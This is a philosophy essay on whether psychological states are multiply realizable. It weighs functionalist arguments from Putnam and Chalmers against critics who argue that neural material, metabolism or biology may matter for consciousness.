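Multiple realizability is the claim that different creatures can have the same psychological properties in physically different forms. Functionalists often treat it as an established fact, and in 1967 Putnam considered it "overwhelmingly probable" that such creatures exist. Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* treats it as an empirical hypothesis and argues that it looks much less likely now. The function something performs limits what it can be made of. Neuroscientists have found that many kinds of activity besides electrical spikes play crucial roles in the brain, so few other materials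 may be able to do everything the brain does.

To judge Putnam's claim, we also need to know what counts as multiple realizability. Seth quotes the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, who say it occurs when "relevantly the same function is performed in relevantly different ways". Both conditions are hard to meet. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour, for example, are physically different but fail the second condition, because they pull corks in the same way.

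An octopus appears to feel pain, and its nervous system is very unlike ours, but it is not a clear case of the same mental state in different machinery, because we should describe pains and nervous systems at the same level of detail. If we define pain loosely, as whatever makes an animal protect an injury and avoid its cause, we should describe the nervous systems equally loosely, and they may turn out to share a mechanism. If we describe the mechanisms in enough detail to distinguish them, we should also describe the pains in more detail, and we can no longer assume that they are the same. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made a similar point in 1999, arguing that multiple realizability looks more common than it is because philosophers compare broad mental categories with narrow categories of brain state.

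The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the dispute as one about how widespread multiple realizability is and, in Polger and Shapiro's case, whether we have good reason to expect more examples, so the critics don't need to show that it never happens. Computers can't settle the dispute. The same software state can occur in a PC and a Mac, but that is evidence about pain only if pain is like a software state, which is what functionalists are trying to establish.

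Losing this bet would hurt Putnam's argument more than Chalmers's. A silicon brain that copied every relevant detail of a human one wouldn't count as multiple realizability by Polger and Shapiro's standard, because it would perform the same functions in relevantly the same way. But it would still have the same organisation in a different material, which is all Chalmers's argument needs. Seth points out that it is logically possible to have the same organisation in a different material without multiple realizability, though he doubts that nature allows this for minds. A functionalist can therefore accept that only something that works very much as a brain does can have a mind like ours, and still deny that it has to be made of flesh.

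### Finer and finer functions

Functionalists can answer all these objections by saying that if a material matters to the mind, it matters because of what it does, which a more detailed functional description can include. Chalmers, for example, thinks the composition of neurons is relevant only because it determines their causal role, so another material with the same role would work just as well.

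Nitric oxide is a good test of whether a mind's material matters. A description of the brain as neurons joined by connections leaves out this gas, but we can add a quantity that spreads in all directions, fades with time and alters the behaviour of every cell it reaches. The expanded description doesn't specify a chemical, so something else could play the same role, including numbers in a sufficiently detailed simulation.

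Not every function can be separated from its material in this way. We can't describe what stomach acid does without mentioning food, for example. Functionalists therefore have to show that the relevant function isn't like digestion. They can plausibly say that nitric oxide matters only through its effects on other parts of the system, which we can also replace. This is harder to say about metabolism if, as some biological theories suggest, feeling is closely connected to how an organism keeps itself alive, because a program can represent a falling energy supply without being in danger of running out.

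The answer also becomes less informative as the functions are specified in more detail. Physicists describe an electron's mass and charge largely by how they make it behave. Chandaria and colleagues note that, on one long-standing view of physics, a complete physical description would be functional at every level. Then "only carbon-based life can be conscious" could count as a functionalist theory, if we defined carbon by everything a carbon atom does. No discovery about the brain could refute a functionalist who accepts this, but that functionalist would no longer disagree with the critics.

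Chalmers's version is slightly less empty, because he lists discoveries that would refute it, such as laws of physics that affect thought and that no computer could simulate, or a mental capacity that depends on infinite precision. However, the list includes nothing that neuroscientists are likely to find out about gases or metabolism. He can accommodate such findings by adding detail to the automaton, and each addition reduces the number of machines that could implement it.

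For their claim to be substantial, functionalists have to choose a level of detail and give a reason for stopping there. They should be able to name physical differences that don't affect the mind, rather than wait for critics to raise them. The reason could be informational closure, or the standard Ma and Kanai apply to simplified models of neurons, which are acceptable as long as they match how the real system responds to interventions. A functionalist who stopped at patterns of firing would be making a bold claim that experiments could undermine. Including detail down to ion channels would be safer, but an ordinary program running on a PC and a Mac would then be a poor analogy for two people in pain.

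Chandaria and colleagues propose a different way to include material in a functional theory. They expand Marr's three levels to five, covering a system's behaviour, its computation, its physical causal structure, its life as an organism and its interaction with its environment. They treat each demand for a particular material as a limit on what can realise the functions at some level, rather than as a sixth level of function. For example, a theory that connects consciousness with electromagnetic fields may include the requirement that a conscious system be causally integrated, and add that fields have to do the integrating.

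They distinguish two kinds of limit. A limit is indirect if the function is what constitutes consciousness, but only a certain mechanism can physically perform it. The weak version of Seth's biological naturalism sets an indirect limit, since it holds that only living things can perform the bodily regulation that consciousness requires. A limit is direct if the mechanism itself is essential, so that another mechanism wouldn't do even if it performed the function perfectly. The meat hypothesis sets a limit of this kind.

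The functionalist's answer works well for indirect limits, because both sides already agree that function is what matters. Describing the function in more detail isn't enough to answer a direct limit, since a critic like Block can grant the whole description and still ask what fills the role. Functionalists then need an argument that realisers can't matter on their own, and their best one is still Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons. Seth's stronger version of biological naturalism is a problem for both sides because it holds that what a living system does can't be separated from what it is. Chandaria and colleagues admit that their scheme can only approximate this view.

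Their proposal is also ambiguous in a way that matters for the PC and the Mac. In some places they write that a system made of the wrong material performs the function but lacks something else that consciousness needs. In others they write that the function isn't genuinely realised without the right material. For computational functions, only the first description is plausible. If a computer without neurotransmitters went through every step of a program that also describes a brain, it would be strange to say it hadn't run the program. A critic who thinks neurotransmitters are essential to feeling should say that the computer is in the right computational state but feels nothing.
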